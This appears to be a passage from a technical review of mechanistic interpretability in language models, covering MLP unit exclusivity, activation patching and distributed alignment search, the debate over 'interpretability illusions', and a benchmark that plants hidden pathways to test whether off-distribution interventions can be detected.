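The results also depend on the choice of natural text. At layer 12, Balogh listed 221 tokens that needed the nonlinearity on average in one part of WikiText-103. The correlation between the old and new averages was 0.041 on other Wikipedia articles and −0.062 on LAMBADA, a collection of fiction passages. Some of the listed tokens occurred as few as 10 times, so many probably made the list by chance. An early finding that the gate separated function words from content words also did not hold up, which is a reason for caution about the grammatical pseudocode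 in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*.

Balogh also replaced layers 10 to 13 simultaneously with linear maps fitted to WikiText-103. Before any retraining, perplexity rose by 17.9% on WikiText-103 and by 36.7% on LAMBADA. Fiction passages like those in LAMBADA may be more sensitive to any damage, but linear maps fitted to encyclopedia text would also be expected to fit other text less well. A small rise in perplexity after linearisation on one corpus therefore need not generalise to other natural text.

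Replacing any single layer of GPT-2 Large raises perplexity by at most 3.7%. Other models depend more on the nonlinearity. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model of a different design, replacing the first layer raises perplexity by 513%, although replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 raises it by less than 4%.

### Why exclusivity depends on the inputs

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* attributes the exclusivity of N2123 and N2 to their weight vectors, which it describes as defining complementary half-spaces. Weights alone cannot make two units exclusive over the full input space unless they point in exactly opposite directions. Let the weight vectors be w₁ and w₂, with an angle θ between them, and take the direction

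u = w₁/‖w₁‖ + w₂/‖w₂‖.

Then w₁·u = ‖w₁‖(1 + cos θ) and w₂·u = ‖w₂‖(1 + cos θ), both positive whenever θ is less than 180°. Moving far enough along u raises both pre-activations above any threshold, so the two half-spaces share an unbounded wedge in which both units fire.

How often inputs fall in the wedge depends on their distribution. The simplest case has thresholds at zero and isotropic inputs, which are equally likely to point in any direction. Only the part of the input in the plane of w₁ and w₂ matters, and its direction is uniform around a circle. Each unit fires on a half-circle, the two half-circles overlap in an angle of π − θ, and the share of inputs that switch on both units is

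(π − θ)/2π.

At least one unit fires on a share (π + θ)/2π, so exclusivity, as Balogh defines it, is 2θ/(π + θ).

| Angle between weight vectors | Both units fire | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 25% | 67% |
| 120° | 16.7% | 80% |
| 150° | 8.3% | 91% |
| 165° | 4.2% | 96% |

Real inputs are not isotropic, and their distribution can affect how often two units fire together more than the angle between their weight vectors does. Units with perpendicular weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both fire on a quarter of isotropic inputs, but they never fire together if the data lie on the line y = −x. If the second vector is instead (−½, √3/2), at 120° to the first, and the data lie on the line halfway between the two vectors, each unit fires whenever the other does. For real data, the correlation between two pre-activations is proportional to w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the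 inputs, so it depends on both the weights and the data.

Exclusivity also depends on the thresholds. Suppose the inputs were isotropic and Gaussian, with thresholds that gave N2 and N2123 their observed firing rates. An angle of roughly 130° would then reproduce the observed share of tokens on which both fire, about 3.7%. If the same inputs were scaled up greatly, the thresholds would become negligible and both units would fire on about 13% of them. Exclusivity would fall from 96% to about 85% with no change in the weights.

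Inputs to GPT-2's MLP layer cannot be lengthened in that way, because normalisation confines them to a bounded surface. On such a surface, two units can be exactly exclusive, meaning that no input makes both fire. After a change of coordinates that absorbs the learned scale and shift, the inputs lie on a sphere, and each unit fires inside a circular cap centred on its adjusted weight vector. If the unit's boundary lies at a fraction τ of the radius from the sphere's centre, the cap has an angular radius of arccos τ. Two caps do not overlap if the angle between their centres is at least the sum of their angular radii. For example, if τ = 0.6 for both units, each cap has an angular radius of 53°, so units whose cap centres are 120° apart can never fire together. If τ = 0.4, each angular radius is 66° and caps at the same separation overlap.

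N2123 and N2 both fire on 18,259 tokens, all of which are in the overlap, so natural text does reach it. The same is true of the other six pairs, which have between 8,522 and 22,756 such tokens each. It is still unclear how large the overlap is compared with the rest of the surface, and whether natural text avoids it more than other inputs do.

Balogh did not measure this, since all the inputs were natural text, including those in the control with random weights. A complementary control would keep the trained weights and change the inputs, for example to random token strings or to vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. If the matched vectors gave the same exclusivity and the same gradient, the mean and covariance of natural activations would be enough to produce the pattern in the trained network.

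The angle between two units' weight vectors can still suggest whether the units are related. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) divides MLP layers into groups of units by clustering their input weight vectors, on the grounds that units with similar vectors tend to fire together. But measuring how often they fire together requires activations from a stated distribution.

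### The follow-up and the larger models

A month after the routing preprint, Balogh's *Darkness Visible* (2026) extended the account of layer 11 to 27 named units: the seven consensus units and 20 exception units, one of which is N2123. The other 3,040 or so units have no individual interpretation. Setting all 20 exception units to zero raised perplexity by 2.1%, while removing the whole layer had raised it by 16.9% in the earlier study. Most of the layer's contribution must therefore come from outside the exception units or from combinations that include other units.

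The follow-up's basic measurements also differ from the earlier preprint's, though both use about half a million tokens of WikiText-103. In the preprint, N2123's output exceeds 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and 1.0 on 6.2%. In the follow-up, the output exceeds 1.0 on 11.3% of tokens, and its absolute value exceeds 0.1 on 70.9%. Taking absolute values could explain part of the difference at 0.1, because GELU's output is below −0.1 for pre-activations between about −1.5 and −0.25. It can't explain the difference at 1.0, because GELU's output never falls below about −0.17.

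The preprints also give conflicting descriptions of the tokens. The first reports that the tokens with no consensus are function words, but the second finds that they are often paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and that function words dominate at full consensus. The first also reports a consensus structure in six of the 12 layers. The second uses stricter criteria, such as how tightly the exception units fire together, and finds nothing comparable before layer 11.

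*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies unit 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer as an entropy neuron, which makes the model's predictions less confident and closer to overall token frequencies. Balogh describes the same unit as suppressing wrong candidates. The two accounts may overlap, since spreading probability more evenly would lower the probabilities of the leading candidates. But adjusting confidence is a matter of degree and does not require a choice between two paths.

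Neither preprint properly tests a larger model. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large using the unit numbers from GPT-2 Small. Unit numbers are arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their weights leaves the layer's function unchanged, so unit 2123 in one model has no relation to unit 2123 in another. In GPT-2 Medium that unit fired on about 2% of tokens at every consensus level, as one would expect of a unit picked at random. Balogh acknowledges that each model needs its own search, but still treats the weaker pattern as consistent with the idea that sharp switching appears only when a layer has too few units. The results are not evidence for or against that idea.

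### Gated models

Balogh did not test gated layers either, although they have largely replaced ReLU and GELU layers, according to *Prox* (2026). Counting on/off patterns in gated models requires a new definition of "on" and "off". A SwiGLU unit outputs SiLU(w·x)·(v·x). When w·x is 3, the gate is open, with a value of about 2.86, but the unit's output still ranges from −5.7 to 5.7 as v·x moves from −2 to 2. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) therefore classifies gated units by the relations among their gate weights, linear input weights and output weights. Two gates could be almost perfectly mutually exclusive on natural text without this determining the sign or size of what either unit adds to the residual stream.

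*SGA-Sparse* (2026), an engineering method, comes closer to binary routing. It computes every gate value, selects some of the units and skips the remaining computation for the others. The selection is binary, but the selected units keep their continuous values. The method trains models to be sparse in this way, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces the same behaviour.

The size of the gate's output also matters in models trained without such a constraint. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) trained language models of 9 and 30 million parameters, then suppressed the large positive gate values in the SwiGLU models. Performance fell at both sizes. A record of only whether each gate was open would have missed the change, because a gate whose value drops from 5 to 1 stays open.

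## How off-distribution activations mislead causal tests

Recording which units fire on natural text does not show what those units do, so researchers change activations while the model is running and observe the output. Balogh, for example, removed a whole MLP layer. But the model may never produce the altered activations by itself, and a researcher can then mistake its response to them for the way it works on natural data.

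### Patching, mean differences and DAS

The most common intervention of this kind is activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's own activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

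A patch can also replace only part of an activation. Let h_src be the activation from the source prompt, h_trg the activation from the target prompt, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

h′ = h_trg + (v·h_src − v·h_trg) v,

which takes its component along v from the source and everything else from the target.

Mean-difference patching needs no source prompt. The researcher averages the activations for two classes of input, A and B, subtracts B's average from A's, and adds the difference to activations from class B. If the model then responds as it does to class A, the difference seems to represent whatever separates the classes.

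Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced, finds the direction or subspace by training. The researcher starts with a simple hypothesis about the computation, for instance that the model stores which of two names came first. The hypothesis predicts what the model should output if that variable took its value from a different prompt. DAS rotates the activations with a matrix Q, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the target, and rotates back:

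h′ = Qᵀ[(I − D) Q h_trg + D Q h_src],

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the copied coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts Q, but not the model, to make the outputs match the predictions. The share of new cases in which they match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This objective depends only on the output, not on whether the patched vectors resemble natural activations, so training can converge on a direction that gives the right output from an unnatural state.

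Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that causal interventions all assume the altered state is realistic for the model, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. Patching a whole component inserts a vector that the model produced on some input, but the surrounding activations come from a different input. Partial patches and mean differences construct new vectors, which the model may not produce on any input.

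### Swapped coordinates

A patch can produce an activation outside the natural set even when the source and target activations are both natural. Grant and colleagues show this with an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If the source is (r, 0) and the target is (0, r), copying the first coordinate from source to target gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2·r from the origin. For a disc or a ball of any dimension, this distance can't exceed √2·r, because the copied part and the retained part each have a length of at most r.

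They also prove which sets avoid the problem. A set is patch-closed if copying any coordinates from one member to another always gives a member. Such a set must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take, because any combination can be built by starting from one member and copying in values from others one at a time, and each copy gives another member. If the set is also convex, it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A square that is tilted relative to the coordinates being swapped is therefore not patch-closed.

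A box guarantees that the patched vector is possible, but the vector may still be very unusual. If a researcher draws sources and targets independently, the copied part of the patched vector is independent of the retained part. The patched vectors then have the natural distribution only if the two parts are also independent in natural activations, so any correlation between them produces some divergence.

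### Divergence in language models

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered residual-stream vectors for three methods:

- mean-difference patching in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, following an earlier experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, with 100 contexts and four token positions;
- sparse autoencoder reconstructions at layer 25 of the same model, with 2,000 vectors;
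- Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to copy, in a Llama-based model, with 1,000 vectors.

They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the points of another. Even two natural samples differ somewhat, so they subtracted the distance between two sets of natural vectors as a baseline. All three methods produced divergence above this baseline, even mean-difference patching, which moves activations along a single direction and still gives the intended behaviour in most cases.

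The paper reports the results only as plots, and the values aren't comparable enough to show which method diverges most. Earth mover's distance is in the units of the activations, whose typical length depends on the model and layer. The mean-difference value is also an average over all layers, while the other two come from single layers. Grant and colleagues presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, but nobody appears to have replicated the measurements independently.

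They stress that divergence does not invalidate the studies that used these methods. Nearly every edited activation is one that no input can produce exactly, as the earlier work on steering showed, so the useful question is whether the divergence affects the conclusion.

### Harmless departures

Some changes to an activation make no difference to what follows. A matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (0, 0), so adding (1, 1) to the matrix's input never changes its output. Vectors like this form the matrix's null-space. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ. The behavioural null-space of ψ, for a set X of natural activations, contains every change v such that

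ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X.

The set of activation changes that don't affect a network's output need not be a linear subspace, unlike a matrix's null-space. If a ReLU unit's pre-activation is −1 on all natural data, raising it by 0.5 leaves the unit off, but raising it by 1.5 switches it on.

An off-distribution patch can also be harmless because the model uses only part of the information in the activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, which are always equal in natural data, and the next layer uses b's sign but not its size. Copying b from a source at (1, 1) to a target at (5, 5) gives (5, 1), which is off-distribution. The output is the same as for (5, 5) because b is still positive, so the patch correctly shows that b's exact size is irrelevant.

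Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something and claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. An experiment that works through an unnatural route can support only the first claim. Similarly, in the matrix example above, adding (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged but changes each row's two products by equal and opposite amounts. This is harmless if the claim is about the output, but misleading if it is about the individual products.

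### A circuit with a hidden pathway

A hidden pathway, in Grant and colleagues' terminology, is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention. They built a small circuit to show how one can produce a misleading result. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and three ReLU units:

- unit 1 computes max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5);
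- unit 2 computes max(0, b − 0.5);
- unit 3 computes max(0, a + b − c − d).

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Class A's two natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with mean (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Class B's two are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with mean (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The intervention adds the mean difference, A minus B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B activation.

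| Activation | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
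| Mean of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patched activations score as class A, but in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. The patch activates unit 3 by making d negative, which never happens naturally. Without unit 3, the natural classifications would be exactly the same, but the patch would fail in case 1. This makes the experiment misleading as evidence that the circuit uses the mean difference to tell the classes apart.

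In case 2, the output flips through unit 1, which is also active for natural class-A activations, but the unit fires for a different reason. For the natural activation (1, 0, 1, 0), input a alone takes it past its threshold. In the patched activation, a and b together bring it exactly to the threshold, and d, which is positive only in class B, adds the 0.25 that takes it past. A check for newly active units would catch case 1 but miss case 2.

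Grant and colleagues propose another check, which moves the patched activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of natural class-A activations. The flip in case 1 then disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. However, the nearest point is the class-A mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0 in the last row of the table, so the circuit does not classify the average of two class-A activations as class A. The nearest point in case 2 is the same mean, so that flip also disappears, even though the flip uses a natural unit. The projection removes every flip in this circuit, so it can't show which of them depended on a hidden pathway.

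The failure at the mean is not just a coincidence of one score being exactly zero. If the biases of units 1 and 2 were −0.6 instead of −0.5, all four natural activations would keep their classes, but every mixture with between 40% and 70% of the first class-A activation would score 0. An activation can therefore lie inside the hull of natural activations without behaving like a natural activation.

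### Dormant changes

A patch can give the expected output in every test and still alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a fourth hidden value to the circuit, supplied by the context and called v₄ here, and replace the single score with scores for three classes:

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3;
- B: 0.25;
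- C: unit 3 + v₄ − 1.

The circuit outputs the class with the highest score, with ties between A and B going to A. In patched case 1, unit 3 has a value of 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v₄ − 0.5. The circuit therefore outputs A if v₄ is below 0.75 and C if it is above.

No natural activation gives C at such a low value of v₄. Unit 3 is off for all of them, so C scores v₄ − 1. To beat a score of 0.25, C needs v₄ to exceed 1.25, and for the second class-A activation it needs v₄ to exceed 1.5. If a researcher tests the patch only in contexts where v₄ is small, it looks like a clean switch from B to A. But when v₄ is 1, the patched circuit answers C, while every natural activation would still give A or B. Patched case 2 doesn't have this side effect because it leaves unit 3 off.

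Ruling out dormant changes would require testing a patch in every context, which is infeasible for a language model. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing the patch in varied contexts. They also propose a training penalty that keeps patched vectors closer to natural ones.

### A direction that borrows its effect

In the circuit above, the researcher chose the direction by averaging. DAS searches for a direction that works, so it can find hidden pathways that nobody would hit by accident. Makelov and colleagues describe a general way for this to happen, which combines two kinds of direction:

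- a disconnected direction, along which natural activations differ between prompts but which later layers ignore;
- a dormant direction, along which natural activations hardly differ but which would change the output if they did.

Patching along either the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect. The source and target activations differ along the disconnected direction, but that difference does not affect the output. They do not differ along the dormant direction, where a change would affect it. Patching along the sum of the two directions does change the output, because the difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation, and part of that movement is along the dormant direction.

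Makelov and colleagues describe a network with one input x and three hidden units that hold (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

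Patching a single unit can have the same effect. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a layer outputs h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural data, so the first two terms cancel. Natural decisions therefore depend only on h₃ and h₄. Yet copying h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to −1, the source's output, which makes h₂ appear to control the decision. The sum of h₁ and h₂ is disconnected, and their difference is dormant. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice unless the layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

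### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a book to". The correct continuation is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in later layers read it and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

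Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in that MLP layer's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The patches came from sentences with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model predict the wrong name. Before patching, the correct name's logit is on average about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's, which is odds of about 33 to 1. They measured how much of this gap each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

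| Patched part | Gap removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

An MLP layer has a large disconnected space, in which changes to the hidden activations don't affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, the layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so this space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Removing the MLP direction's component in this space eliminates most of the direction's effect, which should not happen if the effect came from information that the layer passes on.

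Copying the whole MLP vector includes everything the DAS direction copies, but slightly strengthens the correct answer. Patching the direction therefore works only while the rest of the vector still comes from the target, a combination that does not occur naturally. This patch also makes the MLP layer's output depend strongly on name order, which normally hardly affects it.

In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference. The comparison is less exact there because every direction can affect at least one later layer, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it does not affect three of the heads that copy the name. They also argue for trusting the residual stream more because every layer's output at a token position passes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP layer.

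Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in every MLP layer between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The hidden units receive the feature, so their activations differ along directions that don't affect the layer's output. The output matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that later heads read. Neither condition requires the layer to have learned anything about the task. When they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they still found such a direction in its hidden units, with an even stronger effect.

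The same mechanism may explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, can succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. ROME changes a fact by adding a simple correction to one MLP layer's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. Removing that direction's disconnected part eliminated nearly all of the intervention's effect. Using a dormant pathway is not a flaw in an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But it means that a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

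### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the effect occurs. They reject the word "illusion", however, and regard such directions as real facts about how a network represents information. Natural activations vary along a surface in the hidden space, and that surface need not avoid the directions that the next matrix ignores. A genuine representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and finding one is no reason to dismiss the representation.

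Wu and colleagues support this with the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the genuine carrier of the signal. Its component in the space that the output layer reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch along that component from 5 into 1, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. The test that classified the MLP direction as an illusion would therefore classify the third unit as one too.

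The 20% figure arises because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, while the formula for patching along a direction requires a length of 1. Once the vector is rescaled, the same component transfers the full change and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite. The rescaled test still doesn't separate the two directions, because the supposedly illusory one also passes. The output layer's result depends on only one direction, so the connected part of every candidate lies along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two in this network. In GPT-2, the MLP layer's output depends on 768 directions, so the test is more informative there.

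Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "illusory" and "genuine" are artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating its hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction the genuine one. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's hidden units with the residual stream. Their argument therefore assumes that components such as MLP layers are the right units for an explanation. They defend this assumption by arguing that attention heads and MLP layers have tended to serve different functions.

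The two sides also disagree about the 4.2% of predictions that the MLP direction flipped. Wu and colleagues consider it a failure to find any structure, since they routinely see much higher accuracies, such as about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. They add that the gap measure can exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the gap but barely changes the probabilities. That is a fair warning, but the typical gap in this experiment was large. Removing 46.7% of a gap of 3.5 lowers the odds from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a job, so a component matters if patching it removes half the gap, even if that alone rarely flips the answer.

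Wu and colleagues' criticism of Makelov and colleagues' factual-recall experiment is more damaging. That experiment trained a separate DAS direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained and tested on the same pair may only return the source's answer, and many directions could do that. The objection does not apply to the name-order experiment, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

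Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment and got results close to the original ones. A DAS direction reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP layer's hidden units. They conclude that MLP activations carry hardly any information about name order. Both groups locate the information in the residual stream, and neither thinks the MLP layer normally supplies it.

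The remaining disagreement is partly about what a patch is evidence for. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay, by construction, on the surface that natural activations occupy. In the three-unit network, that surface is the line (x, 0, x). But patching the third unit, which carries the signal on natural data, turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), which is off the line, as is (3, 2, 1). Both give the same output as the natural activation (5, 0, 5), because they differ from it only by a vector in the output layer's null-space. By Grant and colleagues' definition, both departures are therefore harmless to a claim about the output. The difference between them matters only for a claim about which units normally carry the signal, because (3, 2, 1) relies on the second unit, which is always zero on natural data.

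Makelov and colleagues discuss another interpretation of the GPT-2 result. The MLP layer might contain two directions that both encode name order but whose effects cancel, in which case patching one of them would reveal a real mechanism. They consider this unlikely because two strong effects would have to cancel almost exactly, and in many layers. The experiment with random weights is also evidence against it, since the same kind of direction exists in a layer that has learned nothing.

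Their evidence that the MLP direction is dormant comes from sentences about two names. They define dormancy relative to a stated distribution, so a direction that hardly varies on these sentences could still vary a lot on web text or code. If it does, a patch that activates it would be off-distribution for the task but not necessarily for the model, and the pathway the patch uses might have an ordinary function on other text.

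## Telling harmless departures from misleading ones

A patch can change a model's answer through the model's ordinary computation or through a hidden pathway, and the new answer looks the same either way. To rule out a hidden pathway, researchers usually check whether the altered activation is close to natural ones at the layer and token position where they intervened. If it is, they tend to trust the result.

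### Closeness at the site of the intervention

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how language models rate their confidence in an answer they have just given. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. They altered the residual stream at the line break after the answer by steering, by patching, and by replacing the activation with an average over many questions. These interventions changed the model's later confidence rating.

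To check that these changes had not just disrupted the model, Kumaran and colleagues compared the activations before and after. The cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) was above 0.99 every time, and the lengths differed by at most 10%. They also made changes of about the same size at the next token. In the patching experiment, they hid the answer from the model, which lowered its confidence, and then restored the original activation at one position. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24.3% of the confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none, so the size of the change alone does not explain the effect.

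However, a cosine of 0.99 is unusually low at this position, because natural activations from different questions are almost parallel. For 95% of pairs, the cosine is at least 0.998, an angle of at most 3.6°. The stronger of the two main steering settings gave cosines of 0.992 and 0.994, or angles of 6° to 7°. By Kumaran and colleagues' own figures, this setting falls outside the natural range, although they describe all their changes as within it.

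Activations are nearly parallel when they share a large common component. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 100 and a perpendicular part of length 5 that depends on the question. Two activations whose individual parts are perpendicular to each other then have a cosine of 0.9975. An experimenter could replace one individual part with a vector twice as long as any that a question produces, and the cosine would still be 0.994. The same problem arises with the averaged activations in the study. Kumaran and colleagues warn that an average of high- and low-confidence activations does not encode medium confidence, yet its cosine with the originals is 0.999.

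The control at the next token shows that a change of this size is not disruptive at every position. It can't rule out a hidden pathway, because such a pathway might respond to changes at one position and not at the other.

### Pathways planted in language models

Testing whether closeness is enough requires interventions whose mechanism is known, and in an ordinary model it is not. Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added their own hidden pathways to trained models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September 2026 preprint that nobody has independently replicated. They ran about 1.4 million interventions across GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

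The benchmark has two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The difference between the two words' logits gives the model's answer and its margin. An intervention alters the residual vector at the subject or the last token. It succeeds if the model then gives the source prompt's answer.

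Each planted unit reads the normalised input x of a later MLP layer at the last token and computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where u is a fixed direction of length 1. The threshold b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of them. If the largest value is 4.0 and b is 4.4, an intervention that raises u·x to 5.4 makes the unit output 1. Liu and Chen set the strength so that overshooting the threshold by one natural standard deviation changes the logit difference by about 3.

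They planted 24 units at a time. Half respond to directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, so exaggerating a natural difference can activate them. The other half respond to directions in which natural inputs hardly vary, like the dormant directions Makelov and colleagues described.

The pathways come in four families, which differ in how the planted units affect the rest of the model:

- silent: new units write directly to the residual stream;
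- hijack: the pathway drives one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer;
- distributed: the pathway drives 64 such neurons;
- in-range: the pathway drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

The silent, hijack and distributed pathways push individual units out of their natural range, so a researcher could detect them by checking each unit separately. In-range pathways are harder to detect.

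Liu and Chen get the ground truth by switching the planted pathways off. If an intervention succeeds but the answer flips when the pathways are off, they count it as a wrong-mechanism success. "Natural" here refers only to the templated benchmark sentences, since a planted unit might well fire on other text.

### Distance among successful interventions

Liu and Chen score each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score genuine successes higher.

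On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and local-PCA distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes, so a researcher who discarded the most distant successes would tend to keep the misleading ones. On the agreement task, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small change flip the decision, while the natural computation often needs a larger one. For example, suppose the natural computation needs a change of size 5 to flip the decision, but a change of size 2 is enough with a pathway. Any flip after a change of size 2 must then have used the pathway. How far the scores fall below 0.5 probably depends on the strength of the planted units, which Liu and Chen fixed without testing other values.

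Over all interventions, including those that failed, the same two distance measures scored 0.53 to 0.84 at finding cases where a planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin. They give some warning that a pathway is active, but they do not identify which successful interventions to distrust.

Grant and colleagues proposed a test that combines distance with behaviour. It takes the part of the patched vector that lies outside a plane fitted to nearby natural activations, adds that part to other natural activations, and classes it as harmless if the output never changes. Liu and Chen compared this test with three distance measures in a small synthetic network, setting each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the misleading interventions. The distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless null-space changes, while the test flagged 4%.

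The test was less reliable in the language models, with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87, probably because it ignores movement within the fitted plane. An exaggerated natural difference can activate a pathway without leaving the plane, and the test then has nothing to add to the other activations.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the layers after the intervention. It works as follows:

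1. Run the model on natural prompts and group them by answer. For each answer, record the natural range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Run the intervention, and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Run the intervention again, but force each later neuron back into its natural range for that answer. Go through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the previous ones. Call the new logit difference LD′.
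4. Calculate how much of the margin was lost, as a fraction of a typical natural margin:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD)·(LD − LD′)) / median |LD on natural prompts|.

Suppose the median natural margin is 4 and an intervention gives an LD of 5. If clamping reduces the LD to −1, HPC is 1.5, and the answer depended on neurons outside their natural range. If clamping reduces the LD only to 4.6, HPC is 0.1. A harmless change in the null-space does not reach the later neurons, so its HPC is zero.

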